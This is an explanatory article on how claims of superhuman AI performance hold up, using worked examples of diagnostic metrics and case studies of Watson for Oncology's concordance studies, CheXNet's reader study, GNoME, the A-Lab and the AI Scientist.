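# Superhuman AI performance claims that failed under closer scrutiny

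## What a claim of superhuman performance says, and the cases examined

A superhuman claim is a claim that an AI system does a task better than human experts, or achieves something they could not. Such a claim is easy to check in a game, where the score shows who won. In 2011, for example, IBM's question-answering computer Watson outscored the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the American television quiz Jeopardy! Medicine and the natural sciences have no such score, so testing whether a system reads X-rays better than a radiologist, or finds materials that chemists had missed, requires someone to choose the cases, decide what the right answers are and pick the people to compare it with.

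Companies and research groups have made many such claims since about 2013, and some of the best known looked weaker once outsiders checked them. The claims examined here concern Watson as an adviser on cancer treatment, programs that read medical images, and GNoME, which Google DeepMind used to predict hundreds of thousands of new crystals. They also concern the A-Lab, a robot laboratory in California, and automated scientists, systems that propose a research idea, run the experiments and write the paper with little human help.

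### The five parts of a claim

A claim of superhuman performance has five parts. The task is what the system has to do. The test cases are the examples used to test it. The reference standard is the answer that counts as correct. The comparator is the people, with or without tools, whose performance the system has to match or beat. The measure is the number used to rank the results.

A hypothetical program looks at photographs of moles and flags those it classifies as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Its makers test it on photographs of 1,000 moles. Biopsies, which are laboratory examinations of the tissue, have shown that 100 of the moles are melanomas and 900 are harmless. The program flags 90 of the melanomas and wrongly flags 180 of the harmless moles. A typical dermatologist, working from the same photographs, flags 80 of the melanomas and 90 of the harmless moles. "AI beats dermatologists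 at spotting melanoma" would be a fair headline. In the table below, each row after the first changes one part and keeps the other four the same.

| Part changed | New version | Program | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Share of melanomas caught, as above | 90% | 80% |
| Task | Judge the mole with the patient in the room, who can say whether it has grown | 90% | 94% |
| Test cases | Photographs from another clinic, with another camera | 72% | 80% |
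| Reference standard | The joint opinion of three other dermatologists | 88% | 94% |
| Comparator | Specialists who see only skin cancer | 90% | 95% |
| Measure | Share of harmless moles left alone | 80% | 90% |

The program now loses every time. The reason is least obvious in the row on the reference standard. Suppose that the three dermatologists on the panel miss 15 of the 100 melanomas and make no other mistake. The program caught all 15, but they now count as false alarms, so it has 75 correct flags out of a possible 85. The typical dermatologist misses the same 15 as the panel and keeps all 80 correct flags. The program's output hasn't changed, but it loses because it correctly flagged melanomas that the panel missed.

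### The measures

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases identified correctly. The program caught 90 of 100 melanomas, so its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of negative cases identified correctly. The program cleared 720 of 900 harmless moles, so its specificity is 80%. The dermatologist has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Which of the two is better depends on how bad a missed melanoma is compared with a needless biopsy, and that is a matter of judgment. The dermatologist is ahead on accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, by 89% to 81%, because harmless moles outnumber melanomas nine to one. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, is 85% for both. The same results can therefore support a claim that the program is better than the dermatologist, worse, or equal, depending on the measure used.

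Most of these programs output a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which a case is flagged. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that the system scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two melanomas score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless moles score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the melanoma scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a melanoma and a harmless mole, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

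Another common measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Only a third of the program's 270 flags are right, which gives it an F1 of 0.49. The dermatologist gets 0.59.

Concordance is the share of cases in which a system and a group of experts give the same answer. If a computer adviser and a hospital's cancer specialists choose the same treatment for 80 of 100 patients, concordance is 80%. That figure doesn't show who was right about the other 20. A system would have to disagree with the specialists sometimes to outperform them, so perfect concordance would rule out superior performance.

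At least one published claim of "superhuman" performance depends on the choice of measure. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) built a program that reviews research papers and compared its verdicts on 500 submissions to ICLR 2022, a machine-learning conference, with the conference's real decisions. Its F1 was 0.57, against 0.49 for human reviewers, and they call this score superhuman. The humans had higher accuracy, 0.73 to 0.66, and balanced accuracy was nearly equal. The human figures come from an experiment at a different conference, so they cover different papers. The program's F1 also depended heavily on the cut-off score for acceptance. Before the team set it at 6, the same model with the same prompt had an F1 of 0.37. Another model in the comparison accepted 95% of the papers that ICLR had rejected and still had an F1 of 0.55, so a reviewer can beat the human F1 while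 accepting nearly every paper.

Medical researchers have rules for reporting such numbers. Under STARD, the checklist that the EQUATOR Network publishes for studies of diagnostic accuracy, authors identify their study by at least one measure, such as sensitivity, specificity or AUC, and distinguish the test under study from the reference standard. A version for AI came only in 2025, when *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah et al.) set out minimum criteria.

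The claim made for CheXNet, a chest X-ray program from a group at Stanford University, has all five parts. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) announced in *CheXNet* that it detects pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". The task was to judge a single frontal X-ray without the patient's history. The test cases were 420 images from a public collection, and the comparator was four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience. The measure was F1, on which CheXNet scored 0.435 and the average radiologist scored 0.387, a statistically significant gap. One of the four radiologists scored 0.442, so "exceeding" refers to the average of the group.

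Rajpurkar and colleagues used an unusual reference standard in that study. They scored each of the five readers, four radiologists and CheXNet, against the labels of each of the other four in turn, and averaged the results. No laboratory result decided who had pneumonia. The radiologists were therefore both comparator and reference standard, and a radiologist's score depended partly on agreement with CheXNet. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of such comparisons, included only studies in which the human group had not helped establish the correct answers.

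### Kinds of test, and two ways for a test to mislead

An internal test uses unseen cases from the same source as the training data. The CheXNet team randomly split the patients in one collection into three groups with no overlap: 28,744 for training, 1,672 for choosing among versions of the model and 389 for the comparison with radiologists. External validation uses cases from a source that contributed nothing to training. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to train models at some sites and test them at others. The systematic review *Radiology artificial intelligence* covers 535 deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019, and only 77 of them, about one in seven, included external validation.

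External validation matters because programs can learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. Suppose the doctors at the first mole clinic lay a ruler beside any mole that worries them, so that a ruler is visible in 80 of the 100 melanoma photographs and in 45 of the 900 others. A program that detects rulers and ignores moles would reach a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, which is better than the dermatologist. An internal test could not expose the problem because the same doctors photographed the test cases, but at a clinic without rulers the program would detect no melanomas.

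The other problem is data leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the system during training or model selection. The effect can be small. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for leakage in a later version of their reviewing program. The language model's training text could have included conference decisions from 2017 to 2024, but not those from 2025. Balanced accuracy was 69% on the older papers and 66% on the newer ones. With error margins of three to four points, the gap may be due to chance, though the team accept that some leakage may exist.

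A blind test guards against leakage by making the builders fix their predictions before they know the answers. For example, the makers of the mole program could submit its predictions for 200 new moles before the laboratory has examined any of them.

### What the makers announced

Claims that AI outperformed experts were most common in medical imaging. Nagendran and colleagues found 81 non-randomised studies, published up to June 2019, that compared a deep-learning system with clinicians, and 77 of them commented on the comparison in the abstract. Researchers described the system as superior in 23 of these abstracts, comparable or better in 13, and comparable in 25. They wrote that it helped clinicians do better in 14 and that it was not superior in two. Claims of equal or nearly equal performance were therefore more common than claims of superiority.

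IBM's announcement for Watson was more modest than Watson's reputation suggests. *Watson's medical expertise offered commercially* (Fitzgerald, 2013) reported that the company launched its first medical products on 8 February 2013 with the insurer WellPoint and Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. One of them, Interactive Care Insights for Oncology, later became Watson for Oncology. It offered doctors treatment options for individual patients, starting with lung cancer. The press release, Memorial Sloan Kettering's *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, is full of "breakthroughs", but it presents the systems as help for doctors and doesn't compare them with doctors. That comparison appeared in the press, where the trade magazine Managed Care repeated a line from the British edition of Wired that Watson was "better at diagnosing cancer than human doctors". The line also changed the task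 from offering treatment options to diagnosis.

The claim for GNoME concerned scale. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, a post of 29 November 2023, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) announced 2.2 million new crystals, "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". They rated 380,000 of these as the most stable, meaning the least likely to decompose into other compounds. Berkeley Lab (2023) announced that the 380,000 would join the Materials Project, its database of computed materials. The reference standard was a calculation of each crystal's energy, and the comparator was the pace of earlier discovery. Computational searches had added 28,000 stable materials in the previous decade, and the 800 years appear to come from dividing 2.2 million by that rate, which gives 786 years. Counting only the 380,000, which seems the closer match to those 28,000, gives about 136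 years. That would still be an enormous advance if the crystals are as described. According to 404 Media, critics who went through a subset reported that they had yet to find any strikingly novel compounds in it.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory added a claim of autonomy. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published on the same day as the GNoME announcement, reports that robots and planning software made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days of continuous operation.

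The cases also include automated scientists. In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners presented the AI Scientist as the first system to automate machine-learning research from idea to finished paper, at under $15 a paper. They wrote that its papers could pass the acceptance threshold of a top conference, as judged by their own reviewing program. By April 2025 Sakana AI had announced, in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*, that a paper from the second version had passed review by human judges at a conference workshop. In March 2026 Lu and colleagues reported in Nature that one of three submissions had passed, at a workshop that accepts 70% of papers, and that the system could not yet meet the standards of top-tier publications. Throughout, the team's main claim is autonomy, and they do not claim that the papers are better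 than those of human scientists.

### Four outcomes

The word "failed" covers at least four different outcomes for such claims. Suppose again that the makers of the mole program announce that it beats dermatologists. One outcome is refutation, in which an independent group repeats the comparison on new patients, with biopsies and enough cases to tell a real difference from luck, and the dermatologists win. Another is correction. If the makers discover that some of their photographs had the wrong labels and publish a smaller lead, the claim is narrower but may still be sound.

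A third possibility is that nobody ever compared the program with dermatologists, or that the comparison was too weak to show a difference either way. The claim was then never supported, which is a milder finding than refutation because the program may still be as good as its makers say. Finally, two competent groups may disagree about the same results, perhaps over whether the biopsy readings are reliable, and then the claim is still in dispute. Each outcome applies to one version of a system at one time, so a refuted claim about a program from 2017 is poor evidence about a program from 2026.

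Parts of a single announcement can also hold up differently under scrutiny. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team confirmed 36 of their 40 reported successes, marked the other four as inconclusive, and explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. Those changes narrow the claim but do not by themselves settle the argument with the outside critics who, as Chemistry World reported, had concluded that the A-Lab discovered no new materials.

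## What counted as a correct answer: Watson for Oncology

A good reference standard for cancer treatment advice is hard to find. A biopsy can settle whether a mole is a melanoma, but no laboratory test shows which of two chemotherapy regimens a patient should have had, and good oncologists often disagree. IBM and the hospitals that tried Watson for Oncology therefore used local doctors' decisions as the standard and counted how often the system agreed with them. These concordance figures, some above 90%, became the main public evidence for the product.

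### How the product worked

Hospital staff entered a patient's details and pressed a button marked "Ask Watson". The program then listed treatments, with recommended ones in green, options worth considering in orange and treatments it advised against in red. It took in more than 100 facts about each patient, according to The Hospitalist, which covered the system's appearance at a breast cancer conference in 2016.

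Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided which treatment got which colour. Reporters from the health news site STAT watched them do it for a September 2017 investigation, which Scientific American also ran as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Three oncologists and five IBM engineers went through one type of bladder cancer patient after another, including patients whose tumours had survived six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon pointed out that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients. The radiation specialist said that without evidence nobody could know whether an option belonged in green, but the doctors still had to pick a colour.

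The program learned to reproduce these choices. It also searched the medical literature and displayed articles beside its advice, but the articles didn't determine the advice. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. The study it displayed in support covered patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. The training also didn't use information about what happened to patients afterwards, including whether they survived, so it couldn't correct the trainers' mistakes.

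The trainers did not hide their influence. Andrew Seidman, who helped lead the work at Memorial Sloan Kettering, called it "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that the hospital's vast experience was the next best thing to randomised trials. That is a reasonable case for a product that brings New York specialists' opinions to places with few specialists, but IBM promised more in its marketing. A sales representative said that Watson could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran the Watson Health division, said that the amount of data removed the bias, though IBM later said that she had meant Watson in general. Some customers misunderstood what they had bought. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, the head of chest oncology told patients that they were getting "a worldwide consultation".

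### Agreement from 96% down to 33%

IBM publicised results from three hospitals at the 2017 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. The Manipal cancer centre in Bangalore, India, used a tumour board, a group of specialists who decide on treatment together, as the reference standard. Ricci's *Studies show IBM Watson reaches mostly same cancer decisions as doctors* reported that Watson agreed with the board in 96% of lung cancer cases, 93% of rectal cases and 81% of colon cases. At Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, agreement was 83% across several cancers. At Gachon University's hospital in Incheon, South Korea, it was 73% for high-risk colon cancer and 43% for stomach cancer, although IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* puts the stomach figure at 49%.

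Oncologists at one Danish hospital agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases and dropped the project. This less favorable result never appeared in a journal. Leif Jensen of Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen told STAT that the system put too much weight on American studies.

IBM attributed the low stomach cancer figure to differences in guidelines and drug supply, and other studies support similar explanations. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) describes a Chinese lung cancer study in which concordance was 65.8%. The researchers estimated that it would rise to 93.2% if Watson offered two drugs that Chinese doctors use in place of the ones it suggested. Local changes could also lower concordance. After South Korea's health insurance began to pay for newer colorectal cancer drugs, Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy. Concordance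 in metastatic cases (those in which the cancer has spread to other organs) fell from 64.2% to 20.3%, according to *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026).

So concordance partly measures how closely a hospital's habits and budget resemble those of a rich hospital in New York. The same effect may exist among American doctors. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, three breast cancer specialists chose treatments without Watson's help. The one who had practised at Memorial Sloan Kettering picked Watson's green option in 84% of cases, compared with 75% for the others, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

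### When an orange option counts as agreement

Most of the high figures count a case as concordant if the doctors' choice appears anywhere among the green or orange options. The table shows how much this matters. Its first two rows come from *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), which covers 638 cases at Manipal. The other two come from studies at Gachon. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) covers 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer, and *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) covers 69 patients with colorectal cancer.

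| Study | Green only | Green or orange |
|---|---|---|
| Manipal, breast, original decisions | 46% | 73% |
| Manipal, breast, after a second review | 62% | 93% |
| Gachon, stomach | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Gachon, colorectal | 46.4% | 87% |

Enrico Coiera, who wrote a textbook on health informatics, explained the problem with the looser count in a critique of the Manipal paper (Coiera, 2018, *Journal Review*). He noted that the doctors name one treatment while Watson names several, and that the paper doesn't give the length of the orange list. If the list had ten treatments, the doctors' choice would often be on it by luck.

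The meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues has the same split. It covers nine studies with 2,463 patients. Its headline concordance of 81.52% counts orange options as agreement and comes from eight of the studies, with 1,807 patients. Counting only green options gives 52.74% across all nine. The headline figure may also contain an error, because the paper reports 1,473 agreements but its counts by disease stage add up to 1,522, which would make the concordance 84.2%. In the seven studies with a full breakdown, doctors had chosen a treatment that Watson marked red in 9.55% of cases.

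### How 73% became 93%

The Manipal breast cancer study is the one whose reference standard changed. The tumour board had treated the 638 patients between 2014 and 2016, and Watson produced recommendations for all of them in 2016. These matched the board's original decisions in 73% of cases. Because new drugs and guidelines had appeared since those decisions, the board then reconsidered the cases that didn't match, without seeing Watson's recommendations. Concordance rose to 90% in the version Somashekhar presented in December 2016 and to 93% in the published paper. IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* interpreted the rise as a sign that Watson had kept up with the science.

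A second look was reasonable, since a board deciding in 2014 could not choose a drug from 2016. But the board reconsidered only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, so, as Coiera pointed out, concordance could only stay the same or rise. Suppose that a board and a system agree on 73 of 100 patients, and that the board is a little inconsistent but has learned nothing new. If it decided all 100 cases again, it might move away from the system on 10 of the 73 and towards it on 10 of the 27, leaving concordance at 73%. If it decided only the 27 again, those 10 changes would raise concordance to 83%.

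The change was larger at Manipal, where roughly 128 of about 172 initial disagreements became agreements. New treatments may well explain many of these changes, but the study design gives no way to separate their effect from ordinary inconsistency. Healio (2016) reported that the oncologists who entered the cases into Watson did not know what the board had discussed. This blinding guards against people skewing the data to produce a match, but it doesn't help separate the effect of new treatments from inconsistency.

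Coiera therefore disregarded the 93% and went back to the first comparison. The 73% from that comparison still included orange options, so he summed up the study with the stricter finding that Watson and the board recommended the same treatment in 46% of cases. He also cautioned that the study left out some rare types of breast cancer for which Watson had no training. And trained oncologists had read the records and picked out the facts that Watson needed, so the result depended partly on human skill.

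IBM counted agreement with the board as evidence for Watson but did not count disagreement as evidence against it. In metastatic breast cancer, concordance was about 45%, and IBM said in its post that "Watson wasn't wrong" in the cases of disagreement, because the doctors had overridden sound advice to suit individual patients. It gave the example of a woman who wanted a treatment that would not make her hair fall out before her daughter's wedding. Some patients do have such preferences, and a doctor who listens to them will depart from the standard regimen. But if disagreement never counts against Watson, the comparison cannot show that its advice was wrong.

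### What concordance implies about accuracy

Even a perfectly run concordance study could not show that Watson was better than doctors. Suppose each patient has one right treatment, the doctors choose it for 80 patients out of 100, and the system agrees with the doctors on 90. Their scores can differ only on the other 10 patients. If the doctors were right about all 10, the system was wrong about them and its total is 80 − 10 = 70. If the doctors were wrong about all 10 and the system was right, its total is 80 + 10 = 90. A concordance of 90% is therefore consistent with a system that is clearly worse than the doctors, equal to them, or clearly better.

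The general relation is

system's accuracy = doctors' accuracy + share only the system gets right − share only the doctors get right

A concordance study doesn't measure either of the last two terms. It shows only that their sum cannot exceed the rate of disagreement. The table keeps the doctors' accuracy at 80% and gives the possible range of the system's accuracy at several levels of concordance.

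| Concordance | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 93% | 73% | 87% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 73% | 53% | 93% |
| 33% | 13% | 53% |

At 73% concordance, the upper limit is 93%. The doctors make only 20 errors, so even if the system corrects all of them, the doctors must be right and the system wrong in at least seven of the 27 disagreements. At 33%, the Danish result, the system has to be worse than the doctors if each patient has only one right treatment, as the table assumes. Where several treatments are acceptable, the doctors and the system can differ and both be right, so the upper limit at 33% rises to 100%. Concordance, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how good Watson is.

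### A blinded judgment of both sides

In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (2021), an IBM-funded study at Bumrungrad, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues tried to find out who was right when Watson and the hospital's doctors disagreed. They paired treatments the doctors had given in 2017 and 2018 with Watson's green options for the same patients. The two treatments were identical in 166 of the 313 pairs. For the other pairs, a panel of cancer specialists from the same hospital rated both treatments without knowing which came from Watson.

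The panel rejected only Watson's treatment in 47 pairs, only the doctors' in 19 and both in 28. If identical treatments count as acceptable, as the paper assumes, Watson's advice was acceptable in 76% of pairs and the doctors' in 85%. Only Watson's was acceptable in 6% of pairs and only the doctors' in 15%, which accounts for the nine-point difference. The gap was widest in lung cancer, where the panel rejected 24 of Watson's 88 treatments and nine of the doctors'. In breast cancer, it rejected 36 of Watson's 126 treatments and 33 of the doctors'. When the panel accepted both treatments but preferred one, it chose Watson's 18 times and the doctors' 14 times.

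The comparison had biases in both directions. The panel defined an acceptable treatment as one that followed the hospital's own practices, which favored the doctors who worked there. The study also included only cases in which Watson's option was available in Thailand, which favored Watson by excluding the kind of mismatch seen in China and South Korea. The panel met in 2019 or later, when some treatments on both sides were out of date. Even with these limitations, the study is closer to a test of superiority than any of the concordance figures, and the doctors did better. The press claim that Watson outperformed doctors never had support, and this study suggests the opposite, though only at one hospital and by its own standards.

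### STAT's second investigation and IBM's replies

IBM staff had criticised the concordance studies in private. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes slides that Andrew Norden, then the deputy health chief of Watson Health, presented in June and July 2017. One presentation described the studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Norden also co-authored the Manipal breast cancer paper.

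According to the slides, most of Watson's errors came from its training. The training cases were synthetic, meaning that doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had made up the patients. There were 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had used statistics to decide how many were enough. One or two doctors supplied the answers for each type of cancer, and some of their answers departed from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network guidelines, which many American oncologists consult. In the most alarming example, Watson recommended chemotherapy together with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding.

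In product information from February 2017, however, IBM promised customers a comparison with "thousands of historical cases". In 2018, its senior vice president John Kelly still said that Watson had taken in data on all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's historical patients and their results. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) repeats the company's position that Watson's advice was based on data from real patients.

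The made-up cases are easier to defend than the statements about them. Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that the project had begun with real records in 2014, and that IBM switched to made-up cases because old records reflect old standards of care and cover fewer treatment options. That argument has some force, since a system trained on old records would learn outdated treatments. Jonathan Chen, a medical researcher at Stanford, wanted proof that the invented patients resembled real ones. Real records would have made the mix of patients more realistic, but the treatment that Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors preferred would still have counted as the correct answer.

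IBM said the report was "not an accurate or timely representation" of the product (Morris, 2018). It said it had released 11 updates in the past year, some of which added national guidelines. The slides were about a year old when STAT published them, and the updates may have fixed some of the faults. But the first slides date from June 2017, the same month DiSanzo told STAT that doctors would revolt if she took Watson away from them. According to Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018), IBM also called the product a success that had helped in the care of more than 84,000 patients, but that number measures sales and use, not whether the advice was good.

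The evidence on whether Watson harmed patients is weaker than either side's headlines suggest. Morris wrote that no patients were harmed, but STAT said only that the documents do not mention any harm. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that the bevacizumab advice came up while IBM was testing the system and did not concern a real patient. STAT gave examples of bad advice but no error rate, so its report cannot show how often Watson's recommendations were dangerous.

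### Whether Watson needed a trial

In 2017 STAT found no independent study of whether Watson for Oncology worked. The research consisted of conference abstracts, and all but one of the studies came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among the authors, or both. Hospitals in several countries were already paying $200 to $1,000 per patient for Watson products.

Norden argued that IBM did not need to run a trial before selling the system. He told STAT that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes for paratroopers because their value is obvious, and he thought the value of bringing the best information to medical decisions was obvious too. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, argued that a company should have to prove safety and efficacy first.

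The parachute comparison works only where the benefit is huge and the alternative is known to be terrible. A patient at Manipal without Watson still had a board of 12 to 15 cancer specialists. In most cases Watson gave the same advice as the board or listed it as an option, so any benefit had to come from the remaining cases, and nobody knew which advice was right in those. The comparison is more convincing for a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists. Concordance there was close to 100%, but only because the general doctors followed Watson's suggestions almost every time.

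In his slides, Norden gave a commercial reason for avoiding a trial. He wrote that a rigorous study at that point "could be embarrassing at best" and could badly damage the business at worst. He also thought the system as it stood was unlikely to improve costs, quality or guideline compliance.

Some later evidence gives more support to the modest claim that Watson could help doctors. Suwanvecho and colleagues cite a study in which a tumour board used Watson on high-risk breast cancer cases. The board changed 5% of its decisions, and the share that followed guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. In the American study with the three breast cancer specialists, doctors new to breast cancer chose one of Watson's acceptable options in 62.5% of cases without its help and in 87.9% with it, while the specialists stayed at 80.8%. Watson clearly influenced the newcomers, but the study again measured agreement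 with Watson, so it doesn't show whether their patients would have done better.

### The MD Anderson project

Accounts of Watson's troubles often mention MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which spent more than three years and $60 million on a different Watson system before shelving it. MD Anderson was using IBM's technology to build its own adviser, and IBM told STAT that the work was separate from Watson for Oncology. The hospital ended the partnership in February 2017 amid internal allegations of overspending, delays and mismanagement, and an audit found breaches of its purchasing rules.

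Lynda Chin, who had led the project, told STAT that the hardest technical problem at first was getting the computer to read medical records, with their abbreviations, mistakes and personal shorthand. A bigger obstacle was the shortage of data. She said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients was not a large number for finding which groups respond to which drug. Her account helps explain why a system that learns from patients' outcomes was much harder to build than one that learns from doctors' preferences. The project's collapse is not evidence about the accuracy of Watson for Oncology.

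### The sale and later research

In January 2022 IBM announced it was selling the data and analytics business of Watson Health to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. Wu and colleagues later reviewed research on computer advisers for cancer surgery and found 26 studies of Watson for Oncology, more than of any other system. Concordance ranged from 23.2% among 95 breast cancer patients in South Korea to 95.83% among 24 ovarian cancer patients in China. It tended to be lower for older patients and where hospitals lacked the drugs Watson recommended. In the largest study, of 1,977 Chinese breast cancer patients, the doctors attributed 33% of the disagreements to Watson departing from the American guidelines it was supposed to follow.

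Three of the studies measured survival as well as agreement. Two found that colorectal cancer patients lived longer when their treatment matched Watson's advice. In the third, stomach cancer patients with matching treatment survived for 30 months on average and the others for 16.4 months. These results may not be the evidence that had been missing since 2013, because doctors depart from standard treatment most often when a patient is very ill, and very ill patients die sooner whatever they receive. Wu and colleagues raise this problem for one of the colorectal studies, in which advanced disease was associated with both lower concordance and shorter survival. The stomach cancer study reported that the link remained after adjusting for other factors. But all three studies only observed what doctors had chosen, so they could not rule out that the patients who got Watson's treatment were healthier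 to begin with.

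## Who the system was compared with: AI against doctors

The research on Watson for Oncology mostly measured agreement with doctors. Groups that build image-reading programs more often run a reader study, in which doctors and a program judge the same cases and researchers score both against one reference standard. Unlike an agreement rate, a reader study can show that a program is better than doctors. How convincing the result is depends on how many doctors take part, how good they are, and what information and help they have.

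### Choices in a reader study

Researchers usually compare the program with the average doctor. A program can beat the average and still lose to the best doctor, as CheXNet did, and that doctor's patients would be worse off with the program. The result also depends on the doctors' training. In dermatology, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2024) reports that AI assistance helps generalists more than specialists, which suggests that generalists are easier to beat.

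Some clinics have two doctors read every image. Suppose each doctor has a sensitivity of 75%, their misses are independent, and the clinic follows up any image that either doctor flags. The pair overlooks a cancer only if both doctors miss it, which happens for 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of cancers, so the pair's sensitivity is nearly 94%. A program with a sensitivity of 82% would detect more cancers than either doctor alone but fewer than the pair. The pair also raises more false alarms than one doctor. If each doctor has a specificity of 90%, and their false alarms are also independent, the pair's specificity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. In practice, doctors tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so the gain in sensitivity is smaller. Clinics can limit the false alarms by having the doctors discuss their disagreements.

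Researchers also decide what information the doctors get. A radiologist at work normally knows why the patient came in, can look at older images and can ask a colleague. Reader studies often remove these aids so the doctors and the program get the same input. This is a fair way to compare skill at reading a single image, but it probably understates how well the doctors do at work.

### How much four readers can show

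Suppose four radiologists have sensitivities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on the same images, and a program has 82%. The radiologists average 75%, so the program is seven points ahead. To estimate the average for radiologists in general, a statistician would treat the four as a random sample and calculate a 95% confidence interval:

mean ± t × s / √n

Here n is the number of readers, s is the standard deviation of their scores (12.9 points), and t is a multiplier that is large for small samples (3.18 for four readers). The margin is 3.18 × 12.9 / 2, or about 20.5 points, and the interval runs from about 54% to 96%. The average radiologist could easily have a sensitivity of 85%, so the study doesn't show that the program beats radiologists in general.

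Testing the same four people on more images would measure each of them more precisely, but the sample would still be only four people. With 20 readers, five at each of the four levels, the interval would shrink to about 70% to 80%, and the program's 82% would lie above it.

### CheXNet and its four radiologists

Stanford announced CheXNet on 16 November 2017 in Kubota's *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists*, which described the program as better than "expert radiologists working alone". The claim rested on a study that compared CheXNet with four radiologists on 420 X-rays. Rajpurkar and colleagues put CheXNet's lead in F1 at 0.051, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.084. They calculated the interval by randomly resampling the 420 images 10,000 times, always with the same four radiologists. It therefore shows how much the lead might change with other images, but not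 with other radiologists.

Applying the formula above to the four radiologists' F1 scores (0.383, 0.356, 0.365 and 0.442) gives an interval of about 0.325 to 0.448 for the average radiologist, which includes CheXNet's 0.435. This is only a rough check, because each radiologist's score depended on the others' answers, but it suggests that four readers were too few for a claim about "practicing radiologists".

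A bigger problem is that the four radiologists and CheXNet served as one another's reference standard. The F1 between two readers is the same whichever one is treated as correct, because swapping them only exchanges precision and sensitivity. The published averages therefore imply that the radiologists had a mean F1 of about 0.37 with one another and 0.435 with CheXNet. If two radiologists had each flagged 100 images, an F1 of 0.37 would mean they had only 37 in common.

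The result shows only that CheXNet agreed with the radiologists more than they agreed with one another. A program can do that without being better than they are at recognising pneumonia. The majority vote of several radiologists usually agrees with each of them more than they agree with one another, and a program trained on labels from many radiologists' reports may approximate such a vote. Voting tends to cancel individual mistakes, so CheXNet may also have been more accurate, but the study had no independent reference standard with which to check.

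Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge the single frontal view and the missing patient history as limitations, and cite research in which up to 15% of accurate diagnoses required a side view.

### What the pneumonia labels meant

CheXNet was trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. The dataset's creators used software to extract up to 14 diagnoses from the reports that radiologists had written, and did not have radiologists look at every image again. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist in Adelaide, criticised these labels in a blog post in December 2017 and later in a journal paper.

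In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), Oakden-Rayner reviewed about 700 images from ChestX-ray14 and a second collection. The share of positive labels that were correct (the positive predictive value) was mostly 10% to 30% lower than the documentation stated. AuntMinnie's *Study*, a trade press report on the paper, quotes the judgment that these values were "typically quite low", even after allowing for normal disagreement among radiologists.

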